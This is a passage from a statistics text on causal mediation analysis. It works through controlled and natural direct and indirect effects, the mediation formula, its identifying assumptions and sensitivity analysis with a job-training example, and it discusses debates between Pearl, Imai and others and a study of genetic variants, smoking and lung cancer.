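| Everyone enrols (A=1) | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Nobody enrols (A=0) | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Controlled direct effect | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Each value of the mediator has its own controlled direct effect. The programme would raise employment by 10 points if the ministry abolished the certificate, and by 30 points if it gave one to everybody.

Subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect does not, in general, give an indirect effect. The difference is 0.26 with M=0 and 0.06 with M=1. Suppose the programme stopped affecting certificates, so that 30% of people earned one whether or not they enrolled. Its total effect would be 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.16. Subtracting CDE(0) would still leave 0.06, although none of the effect would pass through the certificate.

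### Nested counterfactuals

Natural effects let the mediator differ from person to person. They use the nested counterfactual Y(a, M(a')), the value Y would take if A were set to a and M to the value it would have had under a'. In the structural model,

Y(1, M(0)) = f_Y(1, f_M(0, ε_M), C, ε_Y)

This is a person's employment if they enrolled but had a certificate only if they would have earned one without enrolling. Two effects follow from it:

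- The natural direct effect, NDE = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0)], is the effect of enrolling everyone while each person's certificate status stays as it would be without enrolment.
- The natural indirect effect, NIE = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(1, M(0))], is the effect, with everyone enrolled, of changing each person's certificate status from what it would be without enrolment to what it would be with it.

Without the programme, 30% of people would earn a certificate. In this model the error ε_M is independent of motivation and of ε_Y, so these people have the same job prospects as everyone else apart from the certificate. Therefore

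E[Y(1, M(0))] = 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.47

The NDE is 0.47 − 0.31 = 0.16 and the NIE is 0.67 − 0.47 = 0.20. They add up to the total effect, 0.36, because E[Y(1, M(0))] cancels.

Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, first defined what Pearl later called the "natural" direct effect, calling it the "pure direct effect". They also showed that randomising the treatment is not enough to separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions, even in a crossover trial, where each participant receives both treatments in turn. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, says that researchers then abandoned these effects for nine years, until his 2001 paper gave conditions under which data could identify them.

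Do-notation cannot express Y(1, M(0)), which requires A=1 in the equation for employment and A=0 in the equation for the certificate. Each do-expression describes a single altered model, in which every equation that contains A receives the same value of A. Under do(A=1), the certificate therefore takes the value M(1). Under do(A=1, M=m), everyone has the same certificate status, whereas M(0) can differ from person to person.

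No experiment on A and M produces the nested counterfactual directly either. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2021) explains that a researcher can learn a person's M(0) only by setting A to 0, which rules out setting it to 1 for the same person. Enrolling everyone and giving certificates to a random 30% would not help, because those chosen might not be the people who would have earned one without enrolling. Researchers can still estimate the average from data, but they need assumptions beyond those required for the total effect.

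### Interaction and the order of the two changes

The NDE and NIE come from changing the treatment first and the mediator second. An analyst could equally change the mediator first. If nobody enrolled but everyone had the certificate status that enrolment would have given them, employment would be

E[Y(0, M(1))] = 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.41

The indirect effect is now 0.41 − 0.31 = 0.10, and the direct effect is 0.67 − 0.41 = 0.26. The total effect is still 0.36, but the share attributed to the certificate has halved.

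The two calculations give different results because the programme and the certificate interact. The programme raises the share of people with certificates by 0.5 in both calculations. A certificate adds 0.4 to the probability of employment for people who enrol, which gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. It adds only 0.2 for people who do not enrol, which gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10.

The woman with low motivation from the earlier example shows how this happens for one person. She would earn a certificate and find work only if she enrolled. Enrolling her but withholding the certificate would have no effect on her employment, and neither would giving her the certificate without the training, yet the total effect is 1. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example with the same structure from Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and neither works against the disease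 without the other.

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele divides the total effect into four parts so that cases like hers have a category of their own. For a yes-or-no mediator, define a person's interaction as

I = Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)

Its average in the job-training model is 0.75 − 0.35 − 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.20. The four parts are:

| Part | Formula for one person | Average | Source of the effect |
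|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) | 0.10 | The programme without any certificate |
| Reference interaction | I × M(0) | 0.06 | The programme makes certificates more useful to people who would have had one anyway |
| Mediated interaction | I × (M(1) − M(0)) | 0.10 | The programme produces extra certificates and also makes them more useful |
| Pure indirect effect | (Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)) × (M(1) − M(0)) | 0.10 | The extra certificates, at the value they have without the programme |

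The first two parts add up to the NDE of 0.16, and the last two add up to the NIE of 0.20. Decomposing the total effect in the other order moves the mediated interaction from the indirect to the direct effect. *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* describes it as the less intuitive part and uses three hypothetical clinical examples to distinguish it from pure mediation.

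The mediated interaction is an average across people, so it can differ from the share of people like the woman in the example. Under the structural equations given earlier, 15% of people are like her in that they would earn a certificate only by enrolling and need both the training and the certificate to find work. Their mediated interaction is 1. Another 5% also need the programme to earn a certificate, but either the training or the certificate would be enough for them to find work. Their direct effect and pure indirect effect are both 1, but they can gain only one job, so their mediated interaction is −1. The average is 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10.

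### Two effects called "natural indirect"

Pearl's 2001 paper uses "natural indirect effect" for the version that equals 0.10 here. Other authors use it for the version that equals 0.20, so a reader has to check the formula. Robins and colleagues give both decompositions and label the effects "pure" or "total" to tell them apart.

| Formula | Value | Name with "pure" or "total" | Pearl's name |
|---|---|---|---|
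| E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0)] | 0.16 | Pure direct effect | Natural direct effect |
| E[Y(1)] − E[Y(1, M(0))] | 0.20 | Total indirect effect | Minus the natural indirect effect of changing A from 1 to 0 |
| E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0)] | 0.10 | Pure indirect effect | Natural indirect effect |
| E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0, M(1))] | 0.26 | Total direct effect | Minus the natural direct effect of changing A from 1 to 0 |

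With Pearl's definitions, the natural direct and indirect effects add up to 0.16 + 0.10 = 0.26, which leaves out the mediated interaction. Pearl therefore calculates the total effect as the direct effect of changing A from 0 to 1 minus the indirect effect of changing it from 1 to 0, which gives 0.16 − (−0.20) = 0.36.

Pearl objects to defining the indirect effect as the total effect minus the direct effect. He considers the result redundant and says it describes a change in the wrong direction, which makes it hard to compare with the direct effect. However, the 0.20 is also the employment that would be lost if everyone enrolled but the programme stopped helping people earn certificates.

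Pearl uses both quantities, for different questions. In his example, an enhanced training programme raises students' exam success rate by 0.46, partly by getting them to do more homework. The direct effect is 0.32, so the remaining 0.14, or 30% of the total, depends on the programme increasing homework. The extra homework without the rest of the programme would raise the success rate by only 0.035, or 7% of the total. He calls these the necessary and sufficient components of mediation, respectively. In the job-training model they are 56% and 28%, so a report that "half the effect is mediated" could be correct about one and badly wrong about the other.

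### Linear models and the regression tradition

The distinctions disappear in a linear model without interaction:

M = αA + ε_M

Y = βA + γM + ε_Y

Substituting M(a') into the second equation gives

Y(a, M(a')) = βa + αγa' + γε_M + ε_Y

Changing a from 0 to 1 adds β, and changing a' from 0 to 1 adds αγ, regardless of the other variable's value. Every controlled or natural direct effect therefore equals the path coefficient β, both versions of the indirect effect equal the product αγ, and the total effect is β + αγ. In the earlier example of the remedial programme, a unit of time in the programme has a direct effect of 0.7 on the exam score and an indirect effect through homework of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

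Reuben Baron and David Kenny's 1986 method, which became standard in psychology, relies on this special case. The analyst regresses Y on A and takes the slope as the total effect, then adds M to the regression and takes the new slope of A as the direct effect. The first slope minus the second is the mediated effect. It also equals the slope of M on A times the slope of Y on M with A held constant.

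In the job-training model, with motivation included in every regression and an unlimited sample, the first slope is 0.36, which is the correct total effect. Adding M reduces the slope to about 0.22, leaving an indirect effect of about 0.14. These estimates match neither pair of direct and indirect effects defined above (0.16 and 0.20, or 0.26 and 0.10). A regression without an interaction term averages the certificate's two effects, 0.4 and 0.2, with weights that depend partly on how many people enrol. If only 10% of people enrolled, the regressions would give a direct effect of about 0.25 and an indirect effect of about 0.11, although none of the effects defined above would have changed. Adding the product of A and M to the regression would remove this error, but no single coefficient would represent the direct effect, so the analyst would still have to choose one of the definitions.

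The method can also fail in a linear model. If an unrecorded factor such as aptitude raises both M and Y, comparing people with the same M creates a spurious association between A and Y. Randomising the treatment does not prevent this, because it does not remove the common causes of M and Y. Pearl writes that Charles Judd and Kenny recognised the problem in 1981, but that the influential 1986 article did not mention it and most researchers ignored it.

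Pearl adds that the tradition could not define a direct effect without first assuming that no relevant variable was missing, because it had notation for statistically controlling for M but not for setting it. Suppose M affects A rather than A affecting M. The slope of M on A is still not zero, so the product method can give a nonzero indirect effect. The counterfactual definition correctly gives zero, because setting A doesn't change M. Baron and Kenny's calculation is still valid for linear models without interaction or omitted common causes, but researchers have to argue that their study meets those conditions.

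### Which question each effect answers

In the job-training model, each effect is the predicted result of a different policy. The last three rows apply only if the ministry could add or remove exam preparation without changing anything else about the course.

| Question | Effect | Value |
|---|---|---|
| How much does enrolling everyone raise employment at present? | Total effect | 0.36 |
| How much would it raise employment if the ministry abolished the certificate? | CDE(0) | 0.10 |
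| How much would it raise employment if everyone received a certificate? | CDE(1) | 0.30 |
| How much would it raise employment if the course no longer helped people earn certificates? | NDE (pure direct) | 0.16 |
| How much employment would that change to the course cost if everyone enrolled? | NIE (total indirect) | 0.20 |
| How much would the course's exam preparation achieve on its own? | Pure indirect effect | 0.10 |

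Pearl's 2001 paper gives three examples of why researchers might want to know an effect other than the total effect. One, from the philosopher Germund Hesslow, concerns a contraceptive pill suspected of causing thrombosis. Pregnancy also raises the risk of thrombosis, and the pill prevents pregnancies, so its total effect could be small or even protective. The total effect would also vary with how likely the women were to become pregnant. Pearl says the direct effect is more useful to science because it is a biological relationship that does not depend on marital status or culture.

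This argument fits the controlled direct effect better than the natural one. The NDE is an average whose weights depend on how common the mediator would be without the treatment. If 60% rather than 30% of people would earn the certificate without enrolling, the NDE of the training programme would rise from 0.16 to 0.22, while the controlled effects would remain 0.10 and 0.30. Similarly, if the pill's biological effect differs between pregnant and non-pregnant women, its NDE will vary between populations with different pregnancy rates.

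The second example is a drug that causes headaches, which patients treat with aspirin. Aspirin may itself affect the disease, or change how well the drug works. A health service deciding whether to offer the drug, with patients using aspirin as they do now, needs the total effect. A doctor deciding whether to encourage aspirin during treatment needs the controlled effects of the drug with and without aspirin. A manufacturer planning a version that causes no headaches needs the NDE, since patients would then take only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug.

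The manufacturer's plan disables one effect of the drug and leaves the rest of each patient's behaviour alone, whereas do(headache=0) would also remove headaches that people get for other reasons. The NDE can therefore differ greatly from the controlled effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug, and who benefits from the drug only when also taking aspirin. The NDE for this patient is zero, so the headache-free version would be useless, but the controlled effect with aspirin is not zero.

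The third example is discrimination in hiring. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (1996), a US appeals court asked whether the employer would have acted in the same way if the employee had been of a different race or sex "and everything else had remained the same" (FindLaw text). Pearl reads this as the definition of a natural direct effect, with the applicant's qualifications as the mediator. On this reading, the court's question excludes any effect that race or sex has on hiring through qualifications.

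The court asks about one employee, but an NDE is usually an average over many. The ruling describes an employer who keeps black workers only if they rank in the top quarter of the staff, but keeps white workers who rank in the top half. Race changes the outcome only for workers ranked between the two cut-offs, so the average effect depends on how many workers are there. If an employer favours men for some jobs and women for others, the individual effects can cancel, so an average of zero would not rule out discrimination. A non-zero average would be evidence of it, as Robins and colleagues say.

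Interaction also affects how much a remedy would reduce a disparity. Suppose the job-training figures described hiring, with A=1 for men, A=0 for women, M a qualification and 0.36 the gap between the sexes. If employers treated every applicant as they now treat women, a gap of 0.10 would remain because men are more often qualified. If they treated everyone as they now treat men, the gap would be 0.20. Pearl (2011), in *The Mediation Formula*, says that if the NDE is 20% of the total effect, gender-blind hiring would eliminate 20% of the disparity. Here the NDE is 44% of the total effect, and gender-blind hiring would eliminate 44% of the gap if everyone were treated as men are now, but 72% if everyone were treated as women are now.

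### Controlled or natural effects in public health

In *Mediation misgivings*, Naimi, Kaufman and MacLehose (2014) argue that epidemiologists should usually estimate controlled effects, because their job is to find interventions that improve health. They object that natural effects combine two incompatible states of the same person, require an assumption about those states that no trial can test, and do not correspond to any policy.

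Naimi and colleagues' main example is hormone replacement therapy. Women who take it see doctors more often and have more mammograms, so more of their breast cancers are detected. An indirect effect through screening would compare cancer rates under the mammograms each woman would have with the therapy and under those she would have without it. A health service can offer mammograms to a defined group of women, but they see no way to give an untreated woman exactly the screening she would have had with the therapy. A controlled effect avoids this problem by comparing women with and without the therapy under the same screening schedule.

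Controlled effects also need weaker assumptions, but there is no controlled indirect effect, so they do not show how much of the extra diagnosis comes from screening. Robins and colleagues give a similar example, a trial in which an anti-smoking treatment reduces both high blood pressure and heart attacks. Researchers may ask what fraction of the benefit does not depend on blood pressure, and they could not find out by setting everyone's blood pressure to one level.

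Pearl argues for natural effects on the grounds that many real decisions switch off a mechanism rather than fix a variable. Besides the drug without headaches, he mentions a firm considering whether to conceal a decision from a competitor. The firm needs to know what the decision would achieve without the competitor's reaction, which is a natural direct effect. In the hiring example, a rule against asking applicants their sex could disable the direct arrow if employers had no other way of finding out. He also argues that knowing how an effect divides between mechanisms helps scientists predict what will happen under conditions they have not studied.

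Naimi and colleagues reply that any detailed account of how to "freeze" a mediator or disable an arrow adds a new variable between the treatment and the mediator. The analyst then sets that variable to a value, so the natural effect in the original graph becomes a controlled effect in a larger one. Pearl accepted in 2001 that a more refined model could represent such policies this way, but he considered the extra variables unnatural and unnecessary. The two sides therefore largely agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether an analyst may leave the intervention unspecified.

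Whether the natural direct effect (NDE) can inform an intervention depends on the example. If chemists can remove the ingredient that causes headaches without altering the rest of the drug, much as a nicotine-free cigarette would remove only nicotine, the NDE predicts how well the new version will work, and researchers may be able to estimate it from data on the old one. Naimi and colleagues' claim that natural effects can never inform an intervention is too strong for such a case. For hormone therapy, nobody has proposed a change that would keep the treatment from leading to extra mammograms without altering its other effects, so a policy-maker would learn more from the controlled direct effect.

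## The mediation formula and its assumptions

The figure E[Y(1, M(0))] = 0.47 came from the structural equations of the job-training model, which no ministry would have. A ministry might have a survey of motivation, enrolment, certificates and jobs, but the survey would not record whether each participant would have earned a certificate without enrolling. The mediation formula expresses the nested counterfactual in quantities that the survey does contain:

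E[Y(a, M(a'))] = Σ_c Σ_m E[Y | a, m, c] P(m | a', c) P(c)

The outcome rates come from people who received treatment a. The weights are the frequencies of each mediator value among people who received a' and have the same covariates. If a and a' are equal, the sum over m is E[Y | a, c], and the formula reduces to the adjustment formula for the total effect.

### Deriving the formula

Divide people by their covariates and by the value that M(a') takes for them. For everyone with M(a') = m, the nested counterfactual Y(a, M(a')) is simply Y(a, m). The derivation then takes six steps:

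1. By the rules of probability, E[Y(a, M(a'))] = Σ_c Σ_m E[Y(a, m) | M(a')=m, c] P(M(a')=m | c) P(c).
2. If Y(a, m) is independent of M(a') given C, the first factor becomes E[Y(a, m) | c].
3. If nothing unmeasured confounds A and M, the second factor equals P(M(a')=m | a', c). By consistency, this is P(m | a', c).
4. If nothing unmeasured confounds A and Y, E[Y(a, m) | c] equals E[Y(a, m) | a, c].
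5. If nothing unmeasured confounds M and Y, this equals E[Y(a, m) | a, m, c].
6. By consistency, this equals E[Y | a, m, c].

Steps 4 to 6 are enough to identify E[Y(a, m)], so identifying a controlled direct effect does not require the assumptions in steps 2 and 3. The table lists each assumption with an example of how it could fail.

| Assumption | Formal statement | A possible violation in the job-training example |
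|---|---|---|
| Consistency | M = M(a) if A=a; Y = Y(a, m) if A=a and M=m | Employers value an earned certificate more than one the ministry hands out |
| Positivity | Both treatments occur in every group defined by C, and any m that occurs under a' also occurs under a | The course gives every participant a certificate |
| No unmeasured A–M confounding | M(a') ⫫ A ∣ C | People with more free time are more likely to enrol and to pass the exam |
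| No unmeasured A–Y confounding | Y(a, m) ⫫ A ∣ C | Car owners are more likely to enrol and to find work |
| No unmeasured M–Y confounding | Y(a, m) ⫫ M ∣ A=a, C | Aptitude helps people to pass the exam and to find work |
| Cross-world independence | Y(a, m) ⫫ M(a') ∣ C | Whatever decides who would pass without the course also affects who finds work after it |

In the job-training model, the independent errors guarantee all four independences. Whether anyone should believe the last one about real people is disputed.

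The positivity requirement differs from one effect to another. If the course certified every participant, the formula for E[Y(1, M(0))] would need the employment rate of participants without certificates, and there would be none. The formula for E[Y(0, M(1))] would still work, because it needs only the rate among non-participants with certificates. Nguyen, Schmid and colleagues (2022) stress this difference in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* and point out that several common effects need weaker assumptions than researchers often state.

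### The formula applied to the job-training data

For a = 1 and a' = 0, the formula takes employment rates from participants and certificate rates from non-participants:

- low motivation: 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32
- high motivation: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62

The two groups are equally large, so the average is 0.47, as before. Employment without the programme is 0.31, which gives an NDE of 0.16 and leaves an NIE of 0.20.

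Subtracting one application of the formula from another gives each effect directly:

NDE = Σ_c Σ_m {E[Y | 1, m, c] − E[Y | 0, m, c]} P(m | A=0, c) P(c)

NIE = Σ_c Σ_m E[Y | 1, m, c] {P(m | A=1, c) − P(m | A=0, c)} P(c)

The first line is the weighted average of controlled direct effects mentioned earlier, which here equals 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.16. Pearl describes the indirect effect formula as a version of the product of coefficients that does not require linearity. With a yes-or-no mediator, the formula is a product, here 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20.

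Suppose the ministry forgets to ask about motivation. Participants with and without certificates have employment rates of 0.84 and 0.44, and non-participants have an overall rate of 0.22. The formula without C gives 0.3 × 0.84 + 0.7 × 0.44 = 0.56. The estimated direct effect is 0.56 − 0.22 = 0.34, more than twice the true value. The estimated indirect effect is 0.76 − 0.56 = 0.20, which is still correct.

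Leaving out motivation does not bias the indirect effect, because its estimate uses only comparisons among participants. Motivation is equally common among participants with and without a certificate, so the gap between 0.84 and 0.44 is the true 0.4. The estimate of the direct effect compares participants with non-participants, who are less motivated, so it includes all 18 points of the bias in the raw employment gap. This depends on there being no arrow from C to M. If motivated people also studied harder for the exam, leaving out motivation would bias both effects.

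### Randomising the treatment is not enough

A lottery for training places would remove the problem with motivation, but not the common causes of certificates and jobs. A small example shows how much damage these can do. Let A be randomised and let U be a fair coin that nobody sees. M is 1 if A or U is 1, and Y equals U. The four rows are equally common:

| A | U | M | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
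| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Neither A nor M affects Y, so every direct and indirect effect is zero. Among people with M = 1, however, the treated have an average outcome of 0.5, because treatment gives everyone M = 1 whatever their coin shows. The untreated have M = 1 only if their coin shows 1, so their average outcome is 1. Comparing the two groups suggests a direct effect of −0.5.

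The mediation formula fails for the same reason. Everyone would have M = 1 under treatment, so the formula equates E[Y(0, M(1))] with the mean outcome of untreated people who have M = 1, which is 1. The true value is 0.5. A researcher using the formula would report a direct effect of −0.5 and an indirect effect of +0.5. The researcher could not detect the error from the total effect of zero, because genuine direct and indirect effects can also cancel.

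Pearl uses a linear version of this example to explain the error. If M = A + U and Y = U, treated people with M = 0 must have U = −1, and untreated people with M = 0 must have U = 0. Comparing Y between these groups gives a "direct effect" of −1. Setting M to 0 by intervention would leave everyone's U unchanged and give the correct answer, zero.

Real experiments often have this weakness. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) discusses a well-known study by Nelson, Clawson and Oxley. In 1997 they randomly assigned 136 students to watch one of two newscasts about a Ku Klux Klan rally in Ohio, one presenting the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. Students who saw the public-order version attached more importance to public order, by 0.67 points (standard error 0.30), and were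 less tolerant of the Klan, by 0.54 points (standard error 0.34). The researchers wanted to know whether attaching more importance to public order made the students less tolerant.

The researchers had randomised the newscasts but not the students' attitudes. Imai and colleagues point out that conservatives tend to worry more about public order and are sometimes more sympathetic to groups like the Klan. Ideology could therefore make concern for order look compatible with tolerance, hiding some of the mediation the researchers were looking for.

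### Sequential ignorability and Pearl's conditions

Imai and colleagues state their assumptions in two lines, under the name sequential ignorability. For all values of a, a' and m:

- {Y(a', m), M(a)} ⫫ A | C
- Y(a', m) ⫫ M(a) | A=a, C

They also assume positivity. The first line rules out unmeasured confounding of the treatment with either the mediator or the outcome. The second line contains two assumptions from the earlier table. When a' equals a, it rules out unmeasured M–Y confounding. When a' differs from a, it gives the cross-world independence, because the first line implies that conditioning on A=a does not change the joint distribution of Y(a', m) and M(a) within levels of C.

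Imai and colleagues prefer this form because researchers can interpret the second line to mean that the mediator is as good as randomly assigned among people with the same treatment and covariates. This interpretation is helpful, but it makes the assumption sound more achievable by experiment than it is. Pearl notes that even randomising both the treatment and the mediator would not guarantee cross-world independence, which has to hold naturally in the population.

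Pearl's own conditions concern a set W of measured covariates:

- no member of W is a descendant of A
- W blocks every back-door path from M to Y that does not pass through A
- within levels of W, the effect of A on M is identifiable by some method
- within levels of W, the joint effect of A and M on Y is identifiable by some method

These conditions lead to a more general formula, in which do-expressions replace the conditional probabilities:

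E[Y(a, M(a'))] = Σ_w Σ_m E[Y | do(a, m), w] P(m | do(a'), w) P(w)

In the job-training graph, W can be empty. Every back-door path from M to Y passes through A, and the effect of A on M needs no adjustment. Motivation is necessary only for the last condition.

The words "by some method" include methods other than adjustment. Suppose free time, which nobody has recorded, makes people more likely to enrol and to pass the exam. Sequential ignorability then fails. But suppose also that enrolment affects certificates only through hours attended, which the provider records, and that free time and attendance have no other effect on employment. If free time affects attendance only through enrolment, the front-door formula gives P(m | do(a')). The analyst can use this in the general formula, together with outcome rates adjusted for motivation, so the natural effects are still identifiable.

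In his 2014 article, Pearl called the usual conditions "overly restrictive". He argued that there need not be any adjustment that makes the treatment as good as random, and that different covariates can serve for different parts of the formula. His article appeared with a comment by Imai, Keele, Dustin Tingley and Yamamoto, who proved that the two sets of conditions are equivalent when the treatment is randomised. For observational studies, they conceded that Pearl's conditions sometimes succeed where theirs fail. In one of his graphs, the analyst should adjust for students' language skill in the model for homework and for their intelligence in the model for exam scores, and using both in both models would bias the result. They doubted that social scientists ever know that much about their covariates. They advised adjusting for everything measured before treatment if that makes the treatment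 and mediator as good as random, and otherwise trying several plausible sets of covariates and reporting the range of estimates.

Pearl agreed with most of this but rejected the claim that irrelevant covariates do no harm. He considered the argument circular because whether the mediator is as good as random can depend on which covariates the analyst includes. An adviser's rating, the collider in an earlier example, could cause this problem even if places were assigned by lottery. If the rating reflected both aptitude for exams, which affects only certificates, and contacts among employers, which affect only jobs, adjusting for it would create an association between certificates and jobs.

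The two sides differ mainly over which mistake is more likely. A researcher with thirty questionnaire items and no clear theory is probably more likely to omit a common cause than to include a collider, and Imai and his co-authors give sensible advice for that case. Their advice still relies on assumptions about the graph, because calling the mediator "as good as random" is a claim about what causes it. Under either version of the assumptions, the analyst cannot deal with a confounder that the treatment affects just by adding it to the covariates.

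### When a mediator might be a confounder

All these conditions assume that M comes after A. Suppose the ministry's survey records whether people hold the certificate but not when they earned it. If they earned it on the course, M is a mediator and the direct effect is 0.16. If they already had it and holding it made them more likely to enrol, M is a confounder, none of the programme's effect passes through it, and adjusting for both M and motivation gives the total effect, 0.21.

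Both accounts can produce the same data. A graph in which C affects M, and both affect A, places no restriction on the joint distribution of the three variables, so it fits any survey results. In this particular model, the one clue to which account is right is that motivation and certificates are independent given enrolment, which would be a coincidence on the second account. If the original graph had an arrow from motivation to certificates, that clue would disappear.

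Ghassami (2026), in *Model-Robust Direct Effect Under Confounder-Mediator Ambiguity*, proves that no single formula in the observed data gives the average treatment effect whenever the variable is a confounder and the natural direct effect whenever it is a mediator. Both effects average the same contrast, E[Y | 1, m, c] − E[Y | 0, m, c], but the average treatment effect weights it by how common m is among everyone with covariates c, and the natural direct effect by how common m is among the untreated with those covariates. The two agree if the contrast does not vary with m. With a yes-or-no mediator and covariates that do not alter the interaction, they differ by the interaction multiplied by the difference in weights. In the training example, 55% of the whole population hold certificates, compared with 30% of non-participants in each motivation group, so the difference is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

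Ghassami's application estimates the effect of PFAS, a family of persistent industrial chemicals, on uric acid in the blood. Kidney function could be a mediator, because PFAS may harm the kidneys, or a confounder, because poorly functioning kidneys may clear less PFAS. In survey data on 4,287 American adults, treating kidney function as a mediator gave a natural direct effect of 0.10 mg/dL (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.23). Treating it as a confounder, by averaging over everyone's kidney function, gave an effect of 0.25 mg/dL (0.05 to 0.45). Whether high PFAS levels appear to raise uric acid therefore depends partly on whether the exposure or the change in kidney function came first, which a single blood test cannot show. Many mediation studies do not establish that treatment, mediator and outcome occurred in that order, according to reviews cited by Nguyen and colleagues.

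### Estimating the formula from a sample

An analyst who accepts the assumptions can estimate the formula in several ways. The regression approach fits one model for the mediator and another for the outcome, then combines their predictions. In the job-training model, a linear outcome regression that includes motivation and the product of A and M has coefficients of 0.1 for enrolment, 0.2 for the certificate and 0.2 for the product, so the indirect effect among participants is 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.20. The weighting approach reweights participants until their certificates are as common as those of non-participants with the same motivation. Each participant with a certificate counts 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 times and each one without counts 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 times, so a few people can dominate the estimate in a small sample. (Further weights restore the population's mix of motivation.) Multiply robust estimators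 combine models for the treatment, the mediator and the outcome, and remain correct in large samples if certain combinations of these models are right, even if another is wrong. They do not protect against unmeasured confounding. *Semiparametric causal mediation analysis with high-dimensional mediators* (Zhao, Ping and colleagues, 2026) extends these estimators to many mediators at once and applies them to a trial of solanezumab, a drug intended to slow cognitive decline, with rates of volume change in 43 brain regions as the mediators. The method condenses the regions into one weighted index and estimates the effect through all of them jointly, so the analyst does not have to specify how the regions affect one another. The estimated indirect effect was not statistically significant. The outcome model also leaves out any interaction between the drug and the brain changes, so it could not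 have distinguished the two versions of the indirect effect.

### Genetic variants, smoking and lung cancer

People who carry certain variants in a region of chromosome 15 called 15q25.1 have a higher risk of lung cancer and are more likely to depend on nicotine. The variants might cause cancer only by making people smoke more, or they might act in some other way. VanderWeele, Asomaning and colleagues (2012) used mediation analysis to separate these possibilities in *Genetic variants on 15q25.1, smoking, and lung cancer*.

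The treatment A was the genetic variant, the mediator M was the amount smoked and the outcome Y was lung cancer. The main data came from a case-control study in Massachusetts between 1992 and 2004, which compared people with lung cancer to people without it, and the researchers checked their results in three other studies. Because a case-control study selects people by their outcome, it cannot show directly how common the disease is, but it can estimate odds ratios, which are close to risk ratios when the disease is rare. The total odds ratio is the direct odds ratio times the indirect one. The method also allowed for an interaction between the variant and smoking, and the researchers found one in the data.

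For the variant rs8034191, the pooled odds ratio was 1.26 for the direct effect (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.33) and 1.01 for the indirect effect. Smoking accounted for 3.2% of the increase in risk. For rs1051730, the direct odds ratio was also 1.26, the indirect odds ratio was 1.00, and smoking accounted for 2.3%. The researchers concluded that the variants act mainly through pathways other than how much people smoke.

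Some of the assumptions are unusually safe here. People have their genes before they start to smoke, so A comes before M. Habits and income cannot influence which variants someone inherits, although ancestry could be related to both genes and cancer risk. The weakest assumption is the one about confounding between smoking and cancer. For example, workers exposed to asbestos, which also causes lung cancer, might smoke more than other people.

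Other researchers have reached different answers. Wang, Broderick and colleagues (2011), in *Chromosome 15q25 (CHRNA3-CHRNA5) Variation Impacts Indirectly on Lung Cancer Risk*, studied 4,343 people with lung cancer and 1,479 without. Each copy of the risk variants was associated with smoking about one more cigarette a day, and they argued that this modest difference was enough to explain the association between the variants and lung cancer. *Role of Nicotine Dependence on the Relationship between Variants in the Nicotinic Receptor Genes and Risk of Lung Adenocarcinoma* (2014) studied 661 patients and 1,347 controls, all of whom had smoked. It used nicotine dependence as the mediator instead and attributed about 15% of the association to it.

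Part of the disagreement may concern what the mediator measures. If carriers inhale more smoke from each cigarette, the extra damage counts as a direct effect when M is the number of cigarettes, even though people who never smoked would not suffer it. In that case, one would expect an interaction between the variants and smoking. "Direct" therefore means only that the effect does not pass through the recorded mediator, and the 2012 result does not show that the variants would be dangerous to non-smokers.

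### Sensitivity analysis for an unmeasured common cause

No data can show that the mediator and the outcome have no unmeasured common cause. A sensitivity analysis determines how strong such a cause would have to be to change the conclusion.

Suppose the ministry worries about aptitude, U, which half the people have whether or not they enrol. Suppose also that it raises the probability of employment by an amount δ in every group. For people with certificate status m, the comparison of participants with non-participants then has a bias of

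δ × {P(U=1 | A=1, m) − P(U=1 | A=0, m)}

The analyst does not know these quantities but can try out values for them. One possible set is:

| Share with high aptitude | Participants | Non-participants |
|---|---|---|
| With certificate | 56% | 71% |
| Without certificate | 26% | 41% |

Aptitude is more common among non-participants in both rows because, as in the earlier example of online profiles, they had no course to help them. The difference is 15 percentage points in each row. If δ is 0.2, the bias is 0.2 × (−0.15) = −0.03. The true direct effect would then be 0.19 instead of 0.16, and the indirect effect 0.17 instead of 0.20, since aptitude does not bias the total. To reduce the indirect effect to zero, δ would have to be 0.20/0.15, or about 1.33, which is impossible because no factor can raise a probability by more than 1. Aptitude distributed in this way could change the estimates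 but could not account for the whole indirect effect through the certificate.

In a linear model, one number can represent the problem: the correlation ρ between the errors of M and Y. Imai and colleagues base their sensitivity analysis for linear models on it. With a randomised treatment, the regression slope of Y on M, holding A constant, is

γ + (s_Y / s_M) × ρ / √(1 − ρ²)

where γ is the true effect of M on Y, and s_Y and s_M are the residual standard deviations of the outcome and mediator regressions. Take the remedial programme from the earlier example, to which the school assigned students at random. Suppose regressions on its standardised variables gave slopes of 0.5 for the programme's effect on homework and 0.4 for the effect of homework on exam scores. The implied residual standard deviations are 0.87 for homework and 0.26 for scores. If ρ is 0, the indirect effect is 0.20. If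 ρ is 0.5, it falls to about 0.11, and it reaches zero only when ρ is about 0.79. A teacher can then consider whether motivation, health and home life could plausibly make the errors so strongly correlated.

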